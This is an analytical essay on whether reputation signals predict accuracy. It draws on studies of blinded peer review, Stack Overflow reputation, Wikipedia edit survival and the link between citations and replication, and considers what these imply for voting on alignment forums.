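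The effect of Smith's name is unlikely to be all sound inference. Reviewers rated the paper higher under that name on all six questions they answered about it, including whether its organisation and its figures and tables were appropriate. A Nobel prize might be a reason to trust that the authors handled their data carefully, but it is no reason to rate a table higher when reviewers can see the table for themselves.

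To separate inference from bias, researchers would need to find out later which papers were right. If reviewers use names well, the scores they give with names visible should predict this better than the scores they give with names hidden. Papers with the same score should also be right equally often, whoever wrote them. If papers by well-known authors are right less often than other papers with the same score, reviewers are giving the names too much weight, and if they are right more often, too little. The study has to follow rejected papers too, or it will miss the unknown authors whom reviewers wrongly turned away.

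In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) studied 530 submissions to an academic conference, each of which received both single-blind and double-blind reviews. Reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior coauthors, but their scores were no better at predicting which submissions would eventually be published than those of reviewers who didn't. For the papers that became talks, neither kind of score predicted how good the talk was. An earlier version of the paper concludes that the reviewers' preferences were not based on well-calibrated beliefs about authors.

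Publication is a flawed measure of being right, since journal reviewers may also favour well-known names. That bias should have helped the reviewers who saw names, yet they did no better by this measure. The two kinds of review agreed on only 40% of the top submissions, so there was enough noise to hide a small benefit from seeing names. On this evidence, names affected scores without making them noticeably more accurate.

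On forums, karma and author names are not independent evidence of a post's quality. A reader who sees 150 karma beside a respected name may count two reasons to think the post is good. If many of the upvotes came from people who had noticed the name, the reader is counting the same reason twice. The author's reputation may also come from earlier posts that did well partly because of a few early votes. LessWrong users suspected this kind of cascade when they reviewed the site's posts from 2018.

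A forum could test this by hiding authors' names on a random half of its new posts for the first week. Keeping the writers anonymous would be difficult. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified who wrote anonymised papers 40–50% of the time, rising to 80% for people with at least 100 earlier publications. Regular readers of a small forum would probably recognise its best-known writers too, so the test would be less reliable for the names that have the most influence.

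## Reputation and correct answers on Stack Overflow

If votes track the truth anywhere, they should on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers have answered one another's questions since 2008. Readers can check an answer by running the code, and the person who asked will soon know whether it fixed their problem. Several people often answer the same question, so voters can compare solutions, which readers of an essay about AI risk can rarely do.

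Stack Overflow's version of karma is reputation. The author of an answer gains 10 points for each upvote and another 15 if the person who asked the question marks the answer as accepted. When an answer is downvoted, its author loses 2 points and the voter loses 1. Every upvote on an answer is worth the same, whoever casts it, unlike on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Users can gain at most 200 points a day from votes and edits, which reduces the effect of a burst of attention. Users with at least 20,000 points become "trusted users", who can edit or delete other people's posts.

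In his Joel on Software blog post *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), Stack Overflow co-founder Joel Spolsky explains that upvotes move the most useful answers to the top and show the people who wrote them that their effort helped someone. Neither purpose requires a user's reputation score to measure expertise, but companies have used the site to find and recruit experts, and researchers have often treated reputation as a stand-in for skill.

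### Where the points come from

*Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?* (Wang, German and colleagues, 2021) examined 93,053 users who had at least 1,000 points in March 2017 and had been members for over a year. Most (78.5%) had earned more than half their points from upvotes on answers, but 13.8% had earned more than half from upvotes on questions. One user had 1,926 points after asking three questions and answering one, and 92% of those points came from a single question. A popular question is useful to others with the same problem, but it doesn't show that the person who asked it could have solved it.

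Even among answers, a few earn much of a user's points. The median user in the study had written 60 answers. Typically, 35% of a user's answers earned no points, while the best one earned 12% of all their points and the best five earned 29%.

Reputation is a better sign of answering ability at high scores than at low ones. The share of users' points that came from answers rose with reputation up to about 40,000 points and then levelled off. Jon Skeet, the first user to pass a million points, got almost all of his by answering 34,077 questions. In a separate sample of users with 100 to 1,000 points, 22% had earned most of their points by asking questions.

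The 13.8% figure is probably too low for today, because an upvote on a question was then worth 5 points and is now worth 10. Under the old rule, someone with 300 upvotes on questions and 200 on answers would have earned 1,500 points from questions and 2,000 from answers. Under the new one, they would earn 3,000 from questions, so most of their points would come from asking.

Wang and colleagues propose replacing the total with a "v-index", the largest number *v* such that a user has *v* answers with at least *v* upvotes each. Someone with one answer that got 500 upvotes would have a v-index of 1. This would prevent users from gaining a high reputation from a single popular answer, but it would still reward people for writing a lot, and it correlates at 0.80 with a user's total upvotes. The study didn't test whether people with a high v-index are right more often.

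### Answering well and answering often

Posnett, Warburg and colleagues (2012) argue in *Mining Stack Exchange* that reputation mainly reflects how many questions someone has answered. They instead measured the average score of each person's answers on Server Fault, a site for system administrators in the same Stack Exchange network as Stack Overflow. People whose first five answers put them in the top 5% went on scoring well above everyone else, though by a smaller margin. Scores were almost identical in the first and second halves of a person's time on the site, so by this measure long-standing members had gained reputation without getting better at answering. These scores are still counts of votes, so they can't show whether the high scorers were right.

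A comparison of men and women gives a rough idea of how much the number of answers affects reputation. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow’s Community-Based Question Answering*, Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026) used software to infer users' gender from their names and locations. Among people who had answered questions since 2017, men averaged 1,529 reputation points and women 973. But men had also written more answers, 29.6 on average against 20.2, which works out at about 52 points per answer for men and 48 for women. When a man and a woman had answered the same question, the study found no significant difference in quality. So men had 57% more reputation mostly because they had written more answers.

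*Quantifying the relationship between specialisation and reputation in an online platform* (Livan, Pappalardo and Mantegna, 2022) modelled which users had at least one accepted answer in a given year. From 2009 to 2018, the best predictor was how much a user concentrated on a few topics. The number of posts was the second-best predictor, and by the end of the period it was equally good. Stack Overflow adds points from all topics into one reputation total, so readers can't tell from the total whether a user knows anything about the topic of a particular question.

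### Gaming the system

Some users gain points by cheating. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues read 1,697 posts from the boards where users discuss how the sites are run for *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), and found descriptions of six kinds of manipulation. In a voting ring, friends or duplicate accounts upvote one another. Other users steer rewards to their friends' answers, make pointless edits for 2 points each, or set up bad questions so that an answer can win a badge. The other two kinds harm other users, by downvoting them in revenge or getting their questions closed. Voting rings came up most often, but this is weak evidence that they are the most common kind, because the researchers found the posts by searching for "voting ring".

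The researchers also wrote software to detect manipulation. The software flagged isolated groups whose members mostly answered one another, and individuals whose reputation had jumped suddenly. Stack Overflow had already taken points away from around 60–80% of the flagged users. This suggests that the software finds many real manipulators, but the figure is not the share of all users who cheat. Rings can damage the site's content as well as its rankings. One moderator deleted the account of a ring member whose group had been promoting "low-quality or incorrect content".

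### Whether askers accept the better answer

Amendola and colleagues also compared accepted answers with blind judgements of quality. They used questions with exactly two answers. For each question, ten paid raters who worked in information technology judged the text without seeing names or scores. The panel preferred the accepted answer on 66% of the 184 questions that remained after checks for careless raters. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few questions the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 73%.

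This result may understate how well askers choose, because the raters often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the panel picked the better answer 80% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the askers' mistakes, then 66% agreement between askers and the panel would mean that askers picked the better answer about 77% of the time. In many cases both answers may also have worked, so choosing the worse one would have done no harm.

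Askers may have been influenced by things other than quality. In a larger set of 24,496 questions, the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time, and its author had the higher reputation 56% of the time. Random choice would give slightly under 50% for each. Length predicted acceptance almost as well as the panel's preference did, although the two figures come from different samples. Longer answers may well explain more, and people with high reputations may write better ones, so neither figure proves bias.

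Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to isolate the effect of reputation on votes. They looked at the popularity of the questions a person had answered in the past, because popular questions bring extra points and badges, partly by luck. If people who had this luck then get more votes on a new answer, the badges beside their names are probably one reason. With this method, they estimated that the effect of gold badges on votes was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as an ordinary statistical analysis suggested, and that badges mattered more than the points total. Their estimate for the effect of early votes, which the herding experiments measured directly, was about half the ordinary one. The method assumes that people who answer popular questions don't also write better answers, and the data can't confirm this.

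Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, asked 12 programmers to compare answers from Stack Overflow with answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time and overlooked misinformation in them 39% of the time. When they preferred a wrong answer, they said it was because it was comprehensive and well written. Good writing therefore misled some of the programmers even though the answers were about programming. Twelve people are too few to give a precise rate, and AI models have changed greatly since then, so the experiment doesn't show how often current models make mistakes.

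### Answers that work and are still wrong

Code can run perfectly and still be unsafe, so voters can't tell whether an answer is secure just by trying it. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) collected answers containing Java security code and checked each one by hand against a list of known weaknesses, such as broken encryption methods.

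| Answers | Number checked | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,429 | 45% |
| Accepted by the asker | 536 | 45% |
| By trusted users (20,000 points or more) | 208 | 34% |
| By everyone else | 1,221 | 47% |
| About encrypted connections | 505 | 70% |

Neither acceptance nor votes helped distinguish secure answers from insecure ones. Insecure answers had a higher average score (14 versus 5), but the difference was not statistically significant, so a few very popular answers probably account for it.

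Trusted users gave insecure advice noticeably less often than everyone else (26 of their 72 answers, or 36%, by one count in the paper), so Chen and colleagues are slightly too harsh in concluding that reputation fails too. Below that level, reputation was nearly useless. In a random pair of one secure and one insecure answer, whoever wrote the secure one would have the higher reputation only about 53% of the time. Even the advantage of trusted users is uncertain, because some people wrote several of the answers and may have repeated the same mistake.

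The answers about encrypted connections show how voters went wrong. An app connecting to a server is supposed to check a certificate that proves the server's identity. If the check fails, the programmer sees an error. Many answers simply turned the check off, which removes the error but lets an attacker impersonate the server. The asker runs the code, sees that it works and upvotes the answer. The researchers found 32 near-identical copies of one such answer, 13 of which askers had accepted. One copy included a warning not to use the code in a finished product, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 didn't mention the danger at all.

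Some of these mistakes reached the public. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from the site. It found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those contained at least one insecure snippet.

These rates apply to security code, not to the whole site. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) cites a study of 529,054 pieces of Python code from the site, of which 3,685 (0.7%) used at least one of six insecure practices. Most code has nothing to do with security, so it has little opportunity to be insecure in these ways. Chen and colleagues chose code that appeared in more than one place, so their sample also leans towards widely read answers. Some of the encryption methods they marked as insecure still seemed safe when people first recommended them.

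Old advice can also become wrong. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that 58.4% of the obsolete answers studied were probably already out of date when posted. After someone pointed out that an answer was obsolete, its author or another user updated it only 20.5% of the time. The author kept the points the answer had earned, and people who found it through a search could still upvote it.

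### What carries over to alignment forums

Like Stack Overflow reputation, a high karma total on an alignment forum can come from writing a lot or from a few popular posts, and it adds together karma from different subjects. Someone who earned most of their karma with essays on clear thinking gets the same heavily weighted vote on a technical AI paper as someone who has spent years on the topic. A long, well-written argument will probably impress voters on these forums, as it impressed the programmers.

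Five friends who collude on Stack Overflow can add 5 to an answer's score. On LessWrong, they could add 50 to a post's score with strong votes if each had 25,000 karma. But they would probably be easier to notice on a small forum, where regular users know one another.

The biggest difference is that most claims about AI risk can't be checked by anything like running the code. Some posts are exceptions because they report experiments that other people can repeat or proofs that they can check. For those posts, votes could track the truth about as well as they do for ordinary programming questions. For a claim about how a future AI system will behave, voters are more like the programmer who turned off the certificate check, because they can tell whether an argument seems to work but get no error message if it has a hidden flaw.

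Alignment forums may be better at catching such flaws through discussion, because many of their readers come to argue, while most Stack Overflow visitors want to fix something and leave. But a good objection in the comments doesn't remove the karma a post has already earned. Stack Overflow answers can also collect votes for years from people who have just tried them, whereas most votes on a LessWrong post come too early to reflect whether its predictions came true.

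## Reputation and accuracy on Wikipedia

A forum vote records what a reader thought of a post at the time but doesn't change the post. On Wikipedia, readers can change the text, so everyone who edits an article and leaves a sentence in place has, in effect, let it pass. A sentence that lasts for years has therefore had far more review than most LessWrong posts get, and an editor whose sentences usually last may deserve some trust.

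### Standing without a score

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so anyone can look up what an editor wrote and whether it lasted. It shows no points total beside an editor's name, but editors can give one another barnstars, awards that the giver posts on the recipient's user page. The community elects some editors as administrators, who can lock pages and ban users.

Wikipedia articles don't display their authors' names, so readers rarely know whose work they are trusting. But other editors can see the names in an article's history, and they decide which edits to keep.

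Voters judge candidates for administrator on past behaviour, which may change after the election. *Pushing Your Point of View* (2011) compared administrators' edits in the 180 days before and after their election. It describes four of the ten whose editing changed most by its measure. Two concentrated much more heavily on subjects they already covered, and two switched subjects dramatically. The researchers examined the two who switched further and found no apparent breach of Wikipedia's policies.

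### A reputation score based on what survives

Adler and de Alfaro (2007), in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, proposed calculating reputation from the edit history alone. Authors gain points when later editors keep their work and lose points when later editors undo it. The calculation works like this:

1. Give every author a reputation of 0.1, then go through all revisions in the order people made them. Anonymous authors stay at 0.1.
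2. At each new revision, trace every word to the person who first added it. Someone who restores an article after vandalism gets no credit for having written it.
3. Look back over the last ten versions and give their authors points for any of their text that is still there.
4. Look back over the last three versions and check whether the new revision has moved the article towards or away from its state before each author's edit. Add points if it mostly keeps the author's changes, and subtract points if it mostly undoes them.
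5. Keep every reputation between 0 and 22,026.

In simplified form, the rule for surviving text is:

points gained = 7.85 × (share of the new words kept) × (words added)^0.6 × ln(1 + later editor's reputation)

Because of the exponent, a contribution ten times as long earns only about four times as many points. The rule in step 4 has a similar form but multiplies any loss by 19.

Suppose Ann adds 100 words to an article and Ben is the next person to edit it. The table combines both rules, assuming that Ben changes almost nothing else and that Ann has enough points to lose.

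| What Ben does with Ann's 100 words | Change in Ann's reputation if Ben's is 1,000 | Change if Ben is new |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | +2,120 | +29 |
| Deletes half | +770 | +11 |
| Deletes them all | −10,940 | −151 |

An editor loses points only if another editor deletes more than about 70 of their words, so editors can trim one another's work without harming the author's reputation. An editor who deletes good text also risks losing points if somebody restores it, whereas LessWrong users take no such risk when they downvote a post.

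In Adler and de Alfaro's reputation system for Wikipedia, the judgement of an editor with a reputation of 1,000 counts about 72 times as much as a newcomer's, whereas the largest strong vote on the EA Forum is worth only 16 times a newcomer's vote. Adler and de Alfaro chose this weighting so that established editors could undo spam without fear of reprisals. They also had to start newcomers near zero, because otherwise anyone with a bad record could escape it by opening a new account. But when a newcomer correctly removes an established editor's mistake, the established editor's reputation hardly changes, and that editor can wipe out the newcomer's reputation by putting the mistake back.

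### How well the score predicted survival

Adler and de Alfaro chose their constants using the Italian Wikipedia and then tested the score on 4.8 million revisions from the French one. They compared each author's reputation at the time of an edit with what happened to the edit afterwards. An edit counted as short-lived if the next few revisions undid nearly all of it.

Measured by the amount of text changed, 5.7% of all editing by registered users was short-lived, compared with 23.9% of editing by low-reputation authors. A low reputation was therefore a useful warning, but authors with higher reputations made about two thirds of the short-lived edits.

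"Low reputation" here means a score below about 6.4. Ann would rise above that with one 100-word contribution, even if only a newcomer reviewed it. The test therefore mostly compares editors who are new, or whose work others recently undid, with everyone else. It doesn't show that an editor with 20,000 points is more reliable than one with 2,000.

Counting each author's past edits worked almost as well, and 21.6% of the editing by authors with low counts was short-lived. Adler and de Alfaro argue that if Wikipedia used edit counts as reputation, people would make many pointless edits, and the pointless edits on Stack Overflow suggest that they are right.

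Seven volunteers also rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. They rated 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors as bad. For short-lived edits by other authors, they rated only 16% as bad and 68% as good. Removal is thus fairly good evidence that an edit was bad only when its author has a low reputation. Editors often remove good text because it is out of date or belongs in another article.

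An edit's survival also depends on which page it changes. Yardım, Kristof and colleagues (2018), in *Can Who-Edits-What Predict Edit Survival?*, modeled each edit as a contest between the editor's skill and the difficulty of changing the page. Their model predicted survival significantly better than the editor's reputation alone. An editor who works on quiet pages can therefore build a better record than an equally careful editor who works on abortion or climate change.

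### Awards given at random

It is hard to tell whether recognition improves people's work or just goes to people who were already working hard. To separate the two, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, chose 200 Wikipedia editors from the most active 1% who had never received a barnstar, an informal award for editors. They gave barnstars to 100 of them at random and followed all 200 for 90 days.

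The paper reports that the award raised median output by 60%. However, the median recipient produced 2.94 times as much as in the month before the award, and the median non-recipient 2.21 times as much, a difference of only 33%. The 60% figure makes sense if both totals include that earlier month, since subtracting it leaves 1.94 and 1.21, which differ by 60%. Recipients were also less likely to stop editing.

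The experiment counted edits without checking whether they were accurate, and someone who makes 60% more edits at the same error rate also makes 60% more mistakes.

Twelve recipients later got another barnstar from somebody else, compared with two people in the control group. These twelve had been no more productive than the other recipients, so Restivo and van de Rijt attribute the later awards to prestige. That is plausible, but twelve is a small number, and their edits may have been better in ways the study didn't measure. The first barnstar was no evidence of merit, but other editors couldn't have known this. If the recipients' extra work survived at the usual rate, it would also have raised their scores under Adler and de Alfaro's system, so a lucky award could lead to a record that looks fully earned.

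In a follow-up experiment, Restivo and van de Rijt found that awards increased output only among the most active 1% of editors, and that less active recipients were more likely to quit. Awards worked better for newcomers to the German Wikipedia in Gallus's (2017) *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*. Gallus worked with respected editors to set up an official award and gave it at random to newcomers who had passed a basic check. The award increased the share who were still active the following month by 20%, and an effect remained a year later. This experiment didn't measure accuracy either.

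### Editors who disagree with one another

*The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) found that more politically polarised teams of editors produced better Wikipedia articles. The study covered more than 200,000 articles on politics, social issues and science, and the result held after allowing for article length, the number of edits and the editors' experience. It scored each editor's politics from −1 to 1, based on how much they had written in articles about American conservatism and American liberalism, and measured a team's polarisation as the variance of its members' scores.

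In the 2017 preprint, a one-unit increase in polarisation multiplies the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for the other subjects. Taken at face value, one unit is a very large change, from a team of identical editors to a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase in polarisation of that size would raise the odds by about 12%.

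The polarised teams argued more on their articles' discussion pages, but with less hostility, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources. The number of editors on each side seems to matter. In a survey, editors described bitter conflicts, often ending in bans, when one person tried to correct an article that a like-minded group controlled. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political disagreement among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

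The study can't show that disagreement caused the improvement, because editors chose which articles to work on. People willing to work with opponents may simply be better editors. The measure of politics was also rough. It correlated at 0.35 with party preference among the 28 survey respondents whom the researchers could compare.

More importantly, "quality" here is a grade that software assigned from features of the text. The software matched human graders 63% of the time. Teplitskiy told Nautilus that the criteria include being readable, comprehensive and well-sourced. Good sources probably make an article more accurate, but the researchers didn't check the articles' facts.

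If disagreement does help, one reason may be that Wikipedia has only one article on each topic, so opponents have to agree on a single text. On an alignment forum, people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe and people who don't can write separate posts and collect upvotes from their own side, though some rating systems try to reward agreement across opposed groups.

### Whether text survives because it is true

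*A Jury of Your Peers* (Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues, 2009) is the best test of whether reputation tracks accuracy on Wikipedia. It analysed 1.4 million revisions by registered users of the English Wikipedia and measured the quality of an editor's work by how many later revisions its words survived. Survival is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a false sentence can survive when nobody notices it or when its author keeps putting it back.

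They found some support for this measure. Wikipedia's assessors were more likely to raise an article's grade when its editors had a record of writing text that lasted. A typical difference between editors (one standard deviation) was associated with a gain of about a tenth of a grade over six months, a period in which 90% of the articles didn't improve. Editors with such a record were also less likely to have their next edit reverted (undone by restoring the earlier version).

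But edits were also more likely to be reverted if they removed the words of active editors, whom Halfaker and colleagues defined as those who had edited the article or its discussion page in the previous two weeks. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of active editors whose words an edit removed raised the odds of a revert by 26%, while the same increase in the quality of the editor's own recent work lowered them by only 17%. The effect of removing active editors' words was just as strong for experienced editors with good records, and it held after controlling for how many words the edit removed and how long those words had lasted. Active editors may sometimes be right to defend their text, since they probably know the article well. Still, the same words seem more likely to survive while their author is active.

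Seniority can be misleading too. New editors had more of their work reverted than experienced ones, mostly because people whose work was often reverted gave up, rather than because editors learned from experience. Among editors who stayed for at least a year, the share of their work that was reverted hardly fell over time. Long-serving editors may therefore have been better from the start, or just more acceptable to the people already there.

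Steinsson (2024), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, argues that departures like these changed the English Wikipedia as a whole. People who lost disputes about its rules became demotivated and left, while the winners stayed. Steinsson calls Wikipedia "the Last Good Place on the Internet" in his subtitle, so he evidently thinks the right side won. But the same process would have produced agreement if the wrong side had won. If downvoted dissenters stop writing, as Howard worries, the EA Forum could come to look more united in the same way.

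Persistence matters most in long disputes. *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* describes arguments between a few very active editors who hardly ever change their minds. These debates "rarely conclude on the basis of merit" and usually end when someone intervenes, one side is exhausted or one group clearly outnumbers the other. This is the researchers' impression from reading discussions, and it is hard to reconcile with the constructive arguments that Shi and colleagues found. Both may be true if balanced teams argue well on average but stamina decides the worst disputes.

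Recent work shows how easily researchers can misread the edit history:

- *Contested Citations* (2025) found that scientific disputes generally lasted longer when they involved both registered and anonymous editors than when everyone was registered. The time a claim spends in dispute therefore partly reflects who is arguing about it.
- *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide to studying the site's neutrality, warns that editors may remove text because the person who added it was under a ban, whatever the text said. It also cites evidence that articles become more moderate in tone as they receive more edits. A moderate tone is no guarantee of truth if one side of a dispute is simply right.
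- *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) points out that newcomers often undo their own edits, typically within a minute. Newcomers who edit more are also more likely to have at least one edit rejected, even if their work is no worse.

None of these studies shows how often surviving text is true. To find out, researchers could take factual claims from old versions of articles, hide who wrote them and ask specialists to check them against reliable sources. They could then see whether false claims lasted longer when the editors who wrote them were still active. If so, an editor's record of surviving text would partly reflect how persistently that editor defended it.

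## Citations and whether findings replicate

Scientists who cite a paper pass its claim on to the next reader, much as Wikipedia editors do when they leave a sentence in place. Universities count citations when they hire and promote people. Citations matter less in AI safety than in most sciences, but the field's experimental papers still collect them. Science offers a better check on accuracy than Wikipedia, because researchers have repeated hundreds of published studies to see whether the results hold up.

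### What a citation rewards

Authors cite a paper because it is useful to them, not necessarily because they believe it. According to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, scientists choose citations mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, said that citations reflect a source's "utility" rather than its quality. A striking result is usually a better opening for someone else's paper than a careful study that found no effect.

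Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, list other factors that are associated with high citation counts, including title length, the size of the author's social network and a fashionable topic. Citations can also accumulate much as karma does, because researchers who already have many tend to attract more.

### What a replication tests

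A replication usually counts as a success if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original study and the effect is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong less than 5% of the time.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. The work was part of SCORE, a large programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. By the usual standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

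The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 definitions of success the researchers tried. The most generous definition pools the new data with the original data, which already favoured the claim. The least generous one counts a replication as a failure even if it finds a much larger effect than the original did.

A replication can fail even when the original claim is true. The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original study reported, but about a 64% chance of detecting one half that size. Suppose 50 claims are true but exaggerated twofold, and another 50 are false. Replications like these would confirm about 32 of the true claims and miss 18, while about 49 of the false claims would fail to replicate. More than a quarter of the failures would then be of true claims. A success is much stronger evidence, since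 only about one of the 33 successes would be of a false claim.

### The citation gap

In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations with the results of three earlier replication projects. They used the 80 papers for which experts had bet on the replication result, and counted citations through 2019.

| Where the original papers appeared | Share that replicated | Papers in the citation analysis | Number of these that failed | Later citations that mention the failure |
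|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 39% | 41 | 25 | 12% |
| Economics journals | 61% | 18 | 7 | 9% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 62% | 21 | 8 | 15% |

On average, the papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations in total than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. This is a large difference. A typical paper got 6 to 10 citations a year in the two economics journals and about 40 in *Nature* or *Science*.

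The gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked later citations of 34 of the 40 failed papers and found that only 12% acknowledged that the finding had failed to replicate or that the evidence was mixed. Papers that cited a failed finding averaged 25.6 citations themselves, compared with 23.7 for papers that cited a successful one.

Some press accounts got the numbers wrong. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* says that papers that replicate are "cited 153 times less", which sounds like a ratio. The difference is 153 citations, so if a paper that replicated had 200 citations, a comparable paper that failed to replicate would have about 353, not 30,600. The original paper uses the same misleading phrase. Times Higher Education reported that papers in *Nature* and *Science* that failed to replicate got 38 to 44 more citations a year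 than those that replicated, but those figures are the average yearly citations for all papers in the two journals.

### How solid the gap is

One criticism is that a yes-or-no label oversimplifies the replication projects' results. The psychology project's organisers had warned against treating every failed replication as a false finding. The projects also typically tested only one result from each paper, and in economics this was the first result even if it wasn't the main one. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the size of the replicated effect instead of a label, the pattern was weaker. A full-sized effect was associated with 85 fewer citations than no effect, and the difference just missed statistical significance. Still, random mislabelling would usually shrink a real gap rather than create one, so this criticism doesn't explain the gap.

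Raff (2022) posed a more direct challenge in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysing the data and finding no gap. He objected that the original statistical model assumes that the variance of citation counts equals their average, whereas in the data the average is 438 and the variance is 504,639. He also argued that fields with different citation habits should not be pooled. He instead modelled each field separately, following citations year by year, and found no relationship between replication and citations in psychology, economics or social science. He also added data from medicine, where papers that replicated got more citations.

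These two objections are weaker than they look, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy accounted for differences between the three projects and used error estimates that allow for uneven data. The choice of papers may matter more. Raff had 139 papers and couldn't work out how the original analysis got 80. Raff probably included all 100 psychology replications, plus the 18 in economics and the 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, while Serra-Garcia and Gneezy kept only the 41 psychology papers that had betting markets. They report similar results with nearly all the psychology papers included, but acknowledge that within psychology alone the gap is small and not significant.

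Dougherty and Horne used a larger sample of 190 replications from eight sources, of which 42% succeeded. Citation counts did not predict which ones succeeded. For 100 of the studies, all from psychology, they could also check the first author's total citations and the prestige of the author's institution, and neither predicted success. This is a fairly direct test of whether a scientist's standing indicates that a finding is right.

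Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, looked at 100 attempts to replicate five studies and found that the replicating scientists' h-index did not predict whether they got the original result. A scientist's h-index is the largest number *h* such that they have *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The paper was testing a reply that defenders sometimes give when a finding fails to replicate, which is that the people repeating the study lacked skill.

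Another concern is selection, since replication studies often target splashy papers, which *Why Bad Science Is Sometimes More Appealing Than Good Science*, in Scientific American, notes are more likely than average to fail. The three projects behind the citation gap mostly avoided this by drawing on all the experimental papers in certain journals over a set period. But those were leading journals, and most research attracts far less attention. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that only 1.3% of psychology articles get more than 50 citations within three years. It also finds that citations don't predict replicability.

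The evidence is too mixed to show that unreliable findings get more citations. But a reader who defers to much-cited researchers needs citations to be a useful sign of reliability, and none of these studies of the social sciences found that they are.

Some evidence suggests that citations eventually fall after a failed replication. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers before and after a failed replication. They estimate that the failure reduced citations by 14% on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and that the effect grew with time. Other changes in psychology could have caused part of the decline. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy may have missed a drop of this size because they had only 40 papers that failed to replicate. Either way, researchers keep most of their citations when a famous result fails to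 replicate.

### Why interesting results may be less reliable

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journal reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, and that interesting papers then collect more citations. They call this a possible explanation and say their data can't test it.

The trade-off could produce a gap even if interest and reliability were unrelated in submitted papers. Suppose a journal receives 400 papers, 100 of each combination of interesting or dull and reliable or unreliable, and rejects only those that are both dull and unreliable. All 100 of the dull papers it publishes are reliable, but only 100 of the 200 interesting ones are. Someone who reads only this journal would conclude that interesting findings are less reliable, which is true of the papers it published but not of those it received.

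Surprising findings may replicate less often even if reviewers hold them to the same standard as other findings. A surprising claim is one that earlier evidence made unlikely, so a positive result is more often a fluke. Suppose that half of ordinary claims are true but only a tenth of surprising ones are, and that studies detect 80% of true effects and report an effect 5% of the time when none exists. A positive result will then be right 94% of the time for an ordinary claim and 64% of the time for a surprising one. Reviewers would have to demand stronger evidence for surprising claims to make them as reliable as ordinary ones.

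Dougherty and Horne found that papers in more prestigious journals reported very slightly weaker statistical evidence. In a project to replicate psychology findings, those that the replicating researchers rated as more surprising seemed less likely to replicate, but the evidence for this was not strong.

*Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared 156 biomedical studies that had made the news with later meta-analyses. The meta-analyses confirmed 34% of the studies that were the first on their question and 56% of those that followed up earlier work. The first study to report a link is usually the most newsworthy and has the least evidence behind it, so researchers can easily become famous early for findings that turn out to be wrong.

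### What experts can already tell

Experts can often predict which findings won't replicate. In a prediction market on replication, people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, so the price roughly indicates how likely traders think that is. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that papers with lower prices, which experts considered less likely to replicate, had more citations.

The SCORE programme tested such forecasts on a much larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* describes how one team ran surveys and markets, while another had small groups discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. Together the teams covered 3,000 papers. On the 37 papers used to check both methods, the markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. Given one claim that replicated and one that failed, either method would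 give the one that replicated a higher score about 76% of the time. With only 37 papers, the markets' true accuracy could plausibly be from 57% to 85%.

In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that market prices correlated at 0.43 with the outcomes, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.69, and that a simple survey did worse. They conclude that repeating a study is much more informative than forecasting its result.

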